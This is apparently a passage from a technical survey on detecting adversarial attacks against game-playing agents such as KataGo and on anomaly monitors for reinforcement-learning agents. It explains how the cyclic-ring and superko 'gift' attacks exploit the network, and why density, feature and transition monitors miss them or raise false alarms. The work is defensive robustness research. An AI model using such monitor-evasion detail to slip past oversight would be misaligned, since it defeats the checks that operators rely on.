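| Opponent | Likelihood of the victim's activations |
|---|---|
| The same normal opponent, new data | High |
| Other normal opponents | Almost as high, except in Sumo Humans, where it was as low as for random opponents |
| Opponent taking random actions | Only slightly higher than for the adversary |
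| Adversary | Lowest |

A two-dimensional map of the activations in Kick and Defend showed a similar pattern. The adversary's activations were clearly separate from a normal opponent's and more widely scattered than a random opponent's.

The exception in Sumo Humans is a serious problem for an alarm. The other normal opponents had also trained by self-play and differed from the familiar one mainly in their random starting weights. A threshold that accepted them would also accept random opponents, and the adversary's likelihood was only slightly lower than that of the random opponents. A stricter threshold would cause false alarms against normal opponents. You Shall Not Pass has only one pretrained opponent, so the researchers could not check for the same problem there.

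KataGo would have a similar problem if its density model were fitted only to self-play games, because every human player would be a new kind of opponent. Fitting the model to games against many opponents would reduce false alarms, but it would also widen the range of activations that count as normal, which might then include those from some of an adversary's positions.

The published likelihoods are also averages, whereas an alarm has to classify individual timesteps. Suppose the adversary shifted the average score by only 0.2 standard deviations. With 20,000 independent timesteps, the standard error of each average would be about 0.007 standard deviations, so the shift would be easy to detect. But the AUROC for single timesteps would be 0.56. Gleave and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor a false positive rate, so it is unclear how well their mixture would work as an alarm during a match.

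The victims' activations were almost as unusual against random opponents as against the adversary, yet random opponents won less than 1% of episodes in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. A lifeless opponent that exerted no force did equally badly in those games. Unfamiliarity alone therefore did not cause the victims' defeats. An adversary is rewarded for winning, so its training favors the unfamiliar states in which its particular victim acts badly. A density score would flag both kinds of match, although the victim needed help only against the adversary.

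In Kick and Defend, by contrast, random and lifeless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of episodes. The rules probably explain this more than confusion does, because a motionless goalkeeper still wins whenever the kicker misses.

A density score on activations can also miss an unfamiliar state if its activations resemble those of familiar states. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A Go network that doesn't distinguish a ring from a safe group could have the same problem.

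Selecting better features would help only if the operator knew what to look for. On larger classifiers, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set worked poorly for others. Features chosen to expose rings might similarly miss the gift attack.

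### High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

Generative models learn a density for their training data, but they can assign unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a more likely image.

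Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the typical house-number image had a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as the typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher density to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

Yet these models never generate images of house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how both facts can be true. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

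Kamkari and colleagues give an example with two clouds of data in three dimensions. The normal data form a sheet, wide in two directions and thin in the third, while the unfamiliar data form a thread, wide in only one. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.001 in the thin ones, and the model assigns the thread 1% of its probability. The density at the centre of the thread is then about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, even though 99% of the model's samples come from the sheet. Simple images resemble the thread because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate how many directions the data can vary in around each input, and count an input as familiar only if both this number and its likelihood are high.

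Even in a single Gaussian, the region of highest density can contain very little of the probability. With 128 independent features, density is highest at the exact average, where the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is zero. But normal states have a D² of around 128, with a standard deviation of 16, and almost none are close to zero. A state whose features were all exactly average would therefore be extremely unusual, yet an alarm that reacted only to low density would miss it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a test of whether an input's likelihood is typical of normal data, which can flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The test succeeded in several cases where likelihood alone had failed.

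*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls as images become more complex, and adjusted the likelihood score with an estimate of each image's complexity. The adjusted score performed about as well as the best detectors of the time.

A more accurate density model would not necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The normal data have the same density at −2 and 2, although an anomaly is far more likely to be near 2. Scoring points by this exact density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them from low to high gives 0.92. In their tests on images, Gaussian mixtures that fitted the familiar data better were worse at detecting unfamiliar data.

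Density also depends on the units. Suppose a detector uses KataGo's win estimate as a feature, and estimates near 99% are ten times as dense as estimates near 50%. If the estimates are converted to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the density near 99% becomes only 0.4 times the density near 50%. A density score would then rank the same positions in the opposite order.

### Board density in Go

The simplest novelty score for Go would count how often a position occurred in training. But a 19×19 board has about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, a number that Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) calculated exactly in *Combinatorics of Go*. The 241 million samples in KataGo's 2019 run could cover at most about one in 10¹⁶² of those positions.

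Games also reach new positions quickly. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The sequence of moves became new before move 10 in more than half of the games, and by move 21 in 99% of them. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so positions become new slightly later. Still, by the middle of the game a count would be zero for practically every position, whether or not it contained a ring.

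A kernel density estimate would avoid these zeros by assigning some density to boards that resemble training positions, but matching stones are a poor guide to whether two positions are strategically similar. If half the points were occupied at random, two boards would differ at about 226 of the 361 points. Moving one stone to break a ring changes only two points. The boards with and without the ring would therefore be almost the same distance from any given training position and get nearly the same score, even though KataGo misjudges only one of them.

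Another option is to score the moves instead of the board. Multiplying the policy head's probabilities for the moves played gives a rough density for the whole game, but the product shrinks with every move. If each move had a probability of 0.3, the product would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ after 200 moves, so a fixed threshold would mainly detect long games. Averaging −ln P over the opponent's recent moves avoids this. The average is 1.2 if each move has a probability of 0.3, and 6.9 if each has a probability of 0.001.

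This average might well rise early in a cyclic attack, because the adversary plays many poor moves. But human beginners also play many moves to which KataGo assigns low probability, and KataGo beats them easily. A fair test of the score would therefore compare the adversary's games with beginners' games as well as with self-play.

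## Exploited positions that look ordinary

Whether an exploited position looks unusual depends on how a detector represents it. A simple representation might list the number of stones of each colour, the pattern around each point and the legal moves. All of these can look normal in a cyclic attack, because the ring of stones is a feature of the whole board.

If a white stone replaces one stone of a large black ring, Black has one stone fewer and White has one more, which is well within the normal range. A detector that compares every 5×5 window of the board with windows from training would find at most 25 changed windows, each showing either a stretch of chain or a chain with a gap. Both patterns are common in Go.

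KataGo also misjudges positions that do look strange. Wang and colleagues drew a board by hand on which Black can always win with the simple strategy of connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays itself from there, Black loses 40% of the time. A novelty score might well flag that board, but the position is unlike anything that would occur in a real game.

### Two boards that differ by one stone

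To find out where KataGo's network goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared closed rings with almost identical open ones. One pair comes from a game between KataGo and a team member. Changing the colour of one stone opens the ring and changes the score by at most one point, but it doesn't affect who is winning, which groups survive, how many liberties they have or what the best next moves are. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently.

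Each layer of KataGo's network calculates a set of numbers for every point. One such number, taken across the whole board, forms a channel. Layer 26 of the attacked network has 256 channels. When the researchers compared the two boards, two or three of these channels differed over the entire board, most clearly the ones labelled M4 and K15. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The researchers then made several other comparisons:

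| Comparison | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|
| Doomed ring, closed or open | Strong |
| Safe ring, closed or open | Visible but fainter |
| Ring already broken, with an irrelevant stone moved | Nothing unusual |
| Same closed ring, in the attacked network or a later one trained on rings | Strong |

The error may begin before layer 26. The networks trained on rings already differed sharply from the attacked one around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues suggest that M4 and K15 may only show the error's effects most strongly.

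An alarm could monitor these two channels directly. A Mahalanobis distance over all 256 channel averages could easily miss the change, because a shift of four standard deviations in two independent channels would raise D² by 32, while D² varies by about 23 between normal positions.

Nobody has established what the channels represent. They might respond to the ring itself or to the network's evaluation that the group is safe. In the second case, a doomed ring would produce the same activations as a group that really is safe, and the alarm would not distinguish the two. The fainter difference for the safe ring partly fits this second reading, since opening that ring leaves the group just as safe. Four pairs of boards are too few to show which reading is right or to estimate a false positive rate. Recording both channels on thousands of ordinary positions with safe groups would help with both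 problems.

### How a network might miscount a ring

Wu has proposed an explanation for the misjudgement, based on how a convolutional network could count a group's liberties. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so information from the far side of the board has to travel through many layers. The network could therefore learn the following procedure:

1. Each stone counts the liberties next to it.
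2. It adds this number to the count arriving from its neighbour on one side and passes the sum to the neighbour on the other side.
3. It does the same in the opposite direction.
4. The group's total is the stone's own count plus the counts arriving from all sides.

Passing liberty counts from stone to stone works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. The counts stop growing once they have travelled across the group from its ends. A ring has no ends, so the counts can keep circulating and add the same liberties again on every lap.

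For example, suppose 16 black stones form the border of a 5×5 square, and White has filled all the surrounding points except one outside each corner. The ring has four liberties, so the liberty count at the middle stone of one side is four. Replacing the middle stone of the opposite side with a white one breaks the ring but leaves this count at four, because the removed stone had no liberties of its own.

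| Layers | Count in the broken ring | Count in the closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 |

After eight layers, both counts are correct. The count for the broken ring then stays at four, while the count for the closed ring rises to 16. White needs only four more moves to capture the closed ring, but a network using this procedure would evaluate the position as if Black had plenty of time to save it.

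The network should handle small rings correctly, because a ring around a single empty point fits within the range of a few layers and such rings are so common that the network has many chances to learn them.

KataGo's inputs also mark stones with one, two or three liberties, according to Wu's 2019 paper, so the ring in the example would be marked once White filled one more point. A similar miscount of eyes could explain why these marks don't prevent the error. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two separate eyes can't be captured, however few liberties it has. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an analysis of Leela Zero, Wu reports that the same misjudgement seems to occur with eyes. If the network counts part of an eye several times around a ring, it may treat the group as having two eyes. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive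 in the training data, so the network would then be very confident that the ring is safe.

### Evidence for and against the hypothesis

Wu is more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right, though perhaps not in its details. The main evidence comes from edited positions, where breaking the ring often removes the error. It also seems to make no difference whether the ring's liberties lie outside it or between the ring and the group inside. A commenter objected that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo solves those problems unless there is a large ring.

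Training would do little to teach a network a more complicated procedure if large rings are rare. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. At that rate, KataGo's 2019 run of 4.2 million games would have included fewer than 4,200 games with such a ring. In top professional play, a notable case appears once every few years and is usually reported as news.

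After the attack became known, KataGo's developers set a few tenths of a percent of self-play games to start from positions with rings. Within two months, the network's policy and value outputs had changed dramatically in many such positions. This is good evidence that a lack of examples contributed to the error. It doesn't show whether the network was miscounting liberties, because more examples would probably help either way.

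The vision transformer also misjudges rings, which is evidence against the part of the hypothesis about convolution. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suggest self-play as a likely one, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may explore too little. But the transformer could have made the same error for a different reason. Before their experiment, Wu had written that a transformer might or might not do better.

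Another experiment suggests that architecture does matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other also contained three transformer blocks. The researchers tested both on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo.

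| Measure | Convolutional | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in predicting who will own the ring's points | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Share of games in which the attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |

The ownership predictions run from −1 to 1, so predicting 0 for every point would give a squared error of 1. The mixed network therefore made far fewer confident mistakes, but on average it did no better than predicting 0 everywhere. Its success in play is also limited evidence of robustness, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and did not retrain against either network.

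KataGo now has its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but this doesn't show whether they evaluate ring-shaped groups correctly.

A more direct test would examine the liberty count itself. Ju and colleagues used a suitable method to study ladders, zigzag chases whose result can depend on a stone at the other end of the board. They froze each network and trained only a small new output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. Its predictions were right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. A researcher could train a similar output to predict liberty counts on ordinary groups, then apply it to closed and broken rings. If it predicted many more liberties for the closed ring when both had four, that would support Wu's explanation.

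### A repetition rule that rarely matters

The gift attack uses a much shorter sequence of moves, with no ring. It relies on superko, the rule against repeated positions, to stop the victim from recapturing after giving away two stones.

For example, in a row of three points, the victim has a stone on point 2, and points 1 and 3 are empty. The victim's stones occupy the other points next to point 1, and the adversary's stones occupy the other points next to points 2 and 3.

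| Move | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | Victim | Empty |
| Victim adds a stone | Empty | Victim | Victim |
| Adversary captures both | Adversary | Empty | Empty |
| Victim tries to recapture | Empty | Victim | Empty |

The last row is identical to the first. If the rest of the board hasn't changed, positional superko forbids the recapture. The adversary can then play on point 2 and keep point 3 as an eye. If its group already has one eye elsewhere, this second eye saves it. Some rule sets also take into account whose turn it is and would allow the recapture.

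The project's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which little looked suspicious for more than a hundred moves. The victim's win estimate reached 98% by move 24. The victim first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, and from then on another such gift would save the adversary's whole group. The victim made that gift at move 344, and the adversary had its second eye three moves later. A similar gift on the other side of the board, at move 366, decided the game.

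In the discussion of *Beyond the board*, a post about these attacks, Wu said the error is only two or three moves deep, disagreeing with a reader who suggested that it might lie too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Both the policy and the value head miss it, and their outputs in these positions don't change when Wu changes the superko rule. The rule almost never affects the result, and similar shapes occur fairly often in games where it is irrelevant. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned that the shape is harmless and treats it that way even in the rare cases where it isn't.

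KataGo has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, as Tseng and colleagues point out. But the recapture becomes a possible move only after the adversary has captured the two stones, so the input can't mark it while the victim is evaluating the gift. A detector that checked the legal moves in the current position would be equally late.

A detector for the three-point shape would give an earlier warning, but it would also raise false alarms in many ordinary games. To reduce them, it would have to work out whether the recapture would repeat a position and whether the extra eye would save a group. Even then, the victim might not make the mistake. The team's expert carried out the gift attack when KataGo played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones, even though the shapes were in place each time.

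### Stones that should change nothing

Small changes to a board can also cause errors unrelated to rings or repetition. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two stones to positions from 99 games. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed KataGo's win estimate, computed with 800 visits, by no more than 10 percentage points. They placed the stones inside territory that one player already controlled, where people can usually recognize a wasted move.

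An attack on the value head succeeded if the target's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the judge's before the change and at least 50 points away afterwards. An attack on the choice of move succeeded if the target switched from a good move to one that reduced its win probability by at least 50 points.

| KataGo version | Games with a value error | Games with a bad move |
|---|---|---|
| No search, one added stone | 99% | 70% |
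| No search, up to two added stones | 100% | 92% |
| 50 visits, up to two added stones | 58% | 68% |

The first two rows cover all 99 games, and the last covers 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. A game counts as a success if even one altered position makes the target err. An average game had about 600,000 altered positions to choose from, and finding the value errors without search took about 6,000 evaluations per game, so most wasted stones are harmless.

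Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the successful examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them and, after more thought, in the other 10. They could also confirm every bad move the agent chose without search, and 70% of those it chose with search.

Counting the stones would reveal little here, because adding one stone of each colour leaves the balance between the colours unchanged.

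The move history is more informative. Lan and colleagues found that the network made many of its bad moves because it relied too heavily on the most recent move. They averaged the policy over two versions of the history, one ending with different moves. On the self-play games, this reduced the attack's success rate without search from 84% to 58% for one added stone, and from 100% to 89% for up to two. An alarm could compare the network's outputs for the same board with different recent moves. It would detect errors caused by the history, but probably not the error on rings, which depends on how the stones are arranged.

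### What a detector of known features could catch

A program can detect a solid ring exactly, without a neural network. For any connected group,

enclosed areas = links − stones − filled squares + 1

A link is a pair of neighbouring stones, and a filled square is a 2×2 block of stones. The ring of 16 stones has 16 links and no filled squares, so the formula gives one enclosed area. The broken ring has 15 stones and 14 links, so the formula gives zero. The detector would then ignore areas that contain no enemy stones, because ordinary eyes would otherwise trigger constant alarms. Large, vulnerable rings are rare in normal play, so few of the remaining alarms might be false, especially if the detector also checked whether the ring was already safe.

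The ring may close too late for the alarm to help, however. The project's pages *Positional adversarial training* and *Iterated adversarial training* describe games by four retrained cyclic adversaries:

| Adversary | Ring closed | Ring beyond saving | Ring captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | After move 122 | After move 210 | Move 217 |
| Iterated | By move 80 | By move 193 | Move 231 |
| Atari | By move 102 | Move 222 | Move 223 |
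| Big | Move 198 | Move 198 | Move 233 |

In the last game, the victim's losing move was also the one that closed the ring, so the detector would have had to examine that move before the victim played it.

The formula also misses rings with loose connections. The atari adversary encourages the victim to form bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The opponent normally can't cut the joint, because the player can answer a move on one empty point by playing on the other. The network may treat these stones as connected even though the formula does not. Wang and colleagues' expert suspects that KataGo also treats some rings with a missing stone as complete. A detector that counted every plausible connection would catch more attacks, but it would also flag many groups that can't form a ring.

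Some adversaries leave other visible traces, such as the atari adversary's many capturable stones. The stalling adversary passes on its first four turns, which gives the victim four extra stones. A detector could easily check for both signs, but handicap games also begin with extra stones for one player, and an adversary could learn to win without producing either sign. The variants of the cyclic attack look much alike to people, yet Tseng and colleagues found that a network trained to resist some of them did not reliably recognize the others. A direct test for rings would avoid that problem because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

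A list of known features would still not cover the gift attack, or any weakness that nobody has described. KataGo's developers had already added special inputs for ladders and liberty counts, and extra training positions for a notoriously complicated opening, after people noticed that Go programs handled them badly. Wang and colleagues learned that Go programs misjudged rings only after training the cyclic adversary, so a list drawn up beforehand would not have included rings.

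## Monitoring transitions over time

Most of the detectors described so far score one state at a time. A transition monitor scores the change from one state to the next, or a longer stretch of recent states, so it can detect faults even when each individual state looks normal. Researchers have tested such monitors mainly on simulated robots and simple control tasks. In a board game the rules never change, so the monitor has to model the opponent instead.

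### Ordinary states in an abnormal order

Suppose a spacecraft is 10 metres above the ground and falling at 2 metres per second. One second later it should be at about 8 metres. If the next reading is 12 metres, a density score for single states would look normal, because every landing passes through both heights and only their order is wrong.

A transition consists of a state, the agent's action and the next state. A monitor can detect some faults only by considering all three. For example, if a sensor starts to report the state from ten steps ago, the readings jump once, and then each follows plausibly from the one before. But they no longer match the agent's current actions.

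### Predicting the next state

A dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the actual next state differs too much from the prediction, a detector flags the transition. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) presents an early set of tests for changes in an environment's dynamics, along with a recurrent network that uses earlier states to predict later ones.

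The most common point of comparison is now the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each network in the ensemble predicts a probability distribution for the next state, and the detector draws several samples from each. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state *s*′ to the closest sample *ŝ*′:

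score = min ‖*s*′ − *ŝ*′‖²

Suppose the sampled heights for the spacecraft are 7.7, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4 metres, and the score is the squared distance from the actual height to the closest sample. An actual height of 8.4 scores zero, although it is 0.36 metres above the average prediction, so normal random variation does not cause an alarm. A height of 12 scores about 13. But if a weak engine lowers the height from 8.2 to 7.8, the score is only 0.01. Using the closest sample can therefore hide a small fault, even one that recurs at every step.

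Unlike ensemble variance, this score uses the observed outcome, so it will be high even when the networks all agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

### Windows of recent states

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a test that one-step prediction should fail. They added random noise to an agent's observations from the start of training, so noise alone was not an anomaly. To create the anomaly, they made the noise correlated over time without changing its size.

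In the simplest version, the true state never changes and the agent observes only the noise. If the noise averages zero and successive values are independent, the best prediction is always zero. When the noise becomes correlated, each value is still as far from zero on average, so a model that keeps predicting zero makes errors of the same average size as before. Consistent with this, PEDM's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

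Their own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten states together. For each feature of the state, such as a joint angle, it calculates hundreds of statistics over the window, including peaks, medians and correlations between successive values. It then scores these statistics with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits. The final score is the average over all features.

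The table compares the two detectors on the correlated noise and on faults in Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The Cartpole figures are averages over five kinds of fault, including changes to the pushing force and the body's mass.

| Anomaly | PEDM's AUROC | DEXTER's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise correlated from one step to the next | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Minor faults in Cartpole | 0.65 | 0.75 |
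| Severe faults in Cartpole | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe faults to its need for a longer stretch of data. They suggest using both detectors together.

The two-statistic detector of Aljaafari and colleagues also detects correlated noise, although neither the window's average nor the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones measures correlation directly. They left the reason open, but a possible explanation is that correlation substantially changes both statistics. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten independent values has a standard deviation of 0.32. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, this rises to 0.92 because the values cancel out less. The latest value also becomes closer to the earlier ones, with the sum of squared differences falling from 18 to about 4.

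### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects a shift that is too small to cause an alarm at any single step. If *e*(*t*) is the anomaly score at step *t* and ν is its normal average, the running total is

*g*(*t*) = max(0, *g*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*) − ν − *k*)

The slack *k* makes the total drift back towards zero in normal operation. Suppose ν = 1, *k* = 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 6. If a fault raises the average score to 1.5, the total grows by 0.3 per step and reaches the threshold after 20 steps. A single outlier of 4 adds 2.8, which is below the threshold, and the total then falls back towards zero.

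Nasvytis and colleagues combined this test, without the slack, with DEXTER's scores. On the pure noise, it raised the alarm after an average of 20 to 28 steps, while the same test with PEDM's scores didn't detect the change within the 200-step episodes. They recorded the highest total in each of several normal episodes and used these to set the threshold, aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes. This is a more useful target for Go than 1% of moves, because it limits false alarms over a whole game. However, their published pseudocode resets negative totals to zero in use but not in calibration, so the actual rate could be higher than 1%.

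### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal calibration sets a threshold by ranking new scores among scores from known normal cases. Suppose an operator has 999 normal scores and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest. If a new normal score is drawn independently from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution.

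Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a different guarantee, that their detector will catch a chosen share of anomalies. They train five conditional variational autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current state, and use the reconstruction errors as scores. They set the threshold so that a chosen fraction δ of the errors on normal calibration data fall below it, and the detector raises an alarm when all five errors for a new transition are at or above it. They state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ.

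The calibration uses only normal transitions, so any guarantee it gives applies only to them. With δ = 0.05 and a single autoencoder, about 95% of normal errors would exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. Anomalies would trigger the alarm at least as often if their errors tended to be at least as large as normal ones, but the calibration can't establish that. Even an alarm that sounded at random 95% of the time would have a 95% true positive rate.

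Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms but weakens the claimed guarantee. If the five errors were independent, the alarm would sound for only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of normal transitions. It would also detect an anomaly with errors of normal size only 77% of the time, instead of the claimed 95%.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate. In their experiments on four control tasks, the detector had an overall AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, higher than the four other detectors they tested. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these results do not test the guarantee for any particular δ.

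Transitions within a game are not independent, so an operator who wants a limit on false alarms that holds for whole games should calibrate on one score per game.

### A benchmark on a simulated lander

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs. The researchers then introduced nine kinds of anomaly, each in 20 runs of up to 500 steps, always starting at step 166. PEDM had the highest average AUROC (0.874), but no detector was best on every anomaly.

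The delay in the table is the average number of steps before the best detector raised an alarm. Runs without an alarm count as 334, the number of steps left after the anomaly began.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
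| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Stuck engine | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM ranked the changed movements well but almost never raised an alarm in time. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal transitions, and most anomalous scores were below it. Window statistics detected the scaled movements after 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899.

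The AUROC of 0.636 for the last anomaly is partly due to how the benchmark labels steps. It counts every step after the onset as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the spacecraft moves normally. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that identified all of those and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This isn't a strict limit, because the fault also changes where the spacecraft goes later, but a low AUROC here doesn't necessarily mean that the detector misses the faulty steps.

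No monitor could detect this fault if the agent never fired the main engine. In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) therefore propose that agents run experiments. In their example, an aircraft's engine fails. An agent trained in crosswinds might mistake the failure for wind and increase the fuel flow, whereas an experienced pilot might swing the aircraft from side to side to test the controls. Their agent looks for actions that would make a new environment behave differently from similar ones in training.

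### Matched-time evaluation

One of the eight detectors estimates how quickly the current trajectory moves away from the most similar stretch of a normal trajectory. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when calculated in the ordinary way, but Mittag and colleagues found that the detector was mostly detecting the passage of time.

The usual calculation compares a detector's scores after the anomaly starts with its scores from earlier in the same run. Suppose the score rises from 1 at step 100 to 3 at step 300 in every run, with or without an anomaly. By this calculation, the detector appears to have found the anomaly. Matched-time evaluation instead compares step 300 of the anomalous run with step 300 of a normal run started from the same random seed. Both scores are 3, so the rise doesn't count as a detection.

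Under this comparison the detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance. PEDM's fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. As a further check, the researchers labelled the later part of normal runs as anomalous. The detector that had initially seemed good distinguished these parts from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812.

A test on Go would need the same precaution for any score that uses the win estimate, because that estimate usually approaches 0% or 100% as a game goes on, even without an attack.

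### Six environments and fifteen detectors

In November 2026 Mittag extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, including simulated walking robots and a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. Each environment had ten separately trained agents, so the results depended less on any single agent.

The study's new detector uses two models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reverse model reconstructs the current state from the next state and the same action. The raw score is

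*i*(*t*) = ln(forward likelihood) − ln(reverse likelihood)

The subtraction was meant to cancel the effect of transitions that are merely hard to predict, which should lower both likelihoods. The detector then measures how many standard deviations *i*(*t*) is from its normal average at that timestep and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

It had the best average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. On the weakest anomalies the gap was wider, 0.923 against 0.827. But the reverse model showed no benefit. Mittag tested each part of the method separately:

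| Part of the method | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 |
| Giving the models the agent's action | +0.010 |
| Using a separate normal range for each timestep | +0.009 |
| Adding the reverse model to the forward model | −0.002, not significant |

The forward model alone also raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and Mittag recommends using that simpler version.

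Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and the new one, falsely detected anomalies in normal runs when the evaluation compared early steps with late ones. In a pilot test, this kind of comparison had inflated the apparent benefit of including the action from 0.010 to 0.09.

The main results cover only the four anomalies that Mittag could control reliably in all six environments: sensor noise, missing readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators. These had all been among the easier ones in the earlier benchmark, so the 0.958 is not a direct improvement on the 0.874 from LunarLander. On delayed observations, the new detector's AUROC was about 0.68 in LunarLander and Breakout, no better than PEDM's earlier result. About 5% of normal steps also trigger an alarm at the thresholds used, which would mean around 50 false alarms in a normal run of 1,000 steps.

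### A game with fixed rules

In Go, a position and a legal move determine the next position. A dynamics model can therefore predict every transition in a cyclic attack without error, so its prediction error would not reveal the attack. Mittag notes the same problem in robotics, where an agent can enter unfamiliar states while each transition remains perfectly predictable.

*OIL-AD* (2024), a method for finding anomalies in sequences of decisions, attributes abnormal behaviour to unexpected transitions or to an abnormal intention. Only an abnormal intention is possible in a game with fixed rules. From KataGo's side, one step runs from its own turn to its next turn and includes the opponent's reply. If KataGo plays move *a* in position *s*, the probability of the position *s*′ that it faces next is

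P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = P(opponent's reply | position after *a*)

A transition monitor for Go is therefore a model of how opponents choose their moves.

Experiments like those in *GalilAI* are also less promising in Go. KataGo can explore a position by playing it out against itself without affecting the actual game, but this exploration has the same blind spot for rings as its self-play training.

### Modelling the opponent's moves

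*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) applies such a model to teams of robots that spread out to cover an area. A network learns the distribution of normal actions in each situation, and the monitor flags robots whose movements do not fit it. The robots share a task, so their normal behaviour varies fairly little, much less than that of Go opponents.

A method for opponents that suddenly change strategy comes from Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*. If the assumed policy gives the observed move a probability of *p*, the error for that move is 1 − *p*. An opponent who really follows the policy has an expected error of

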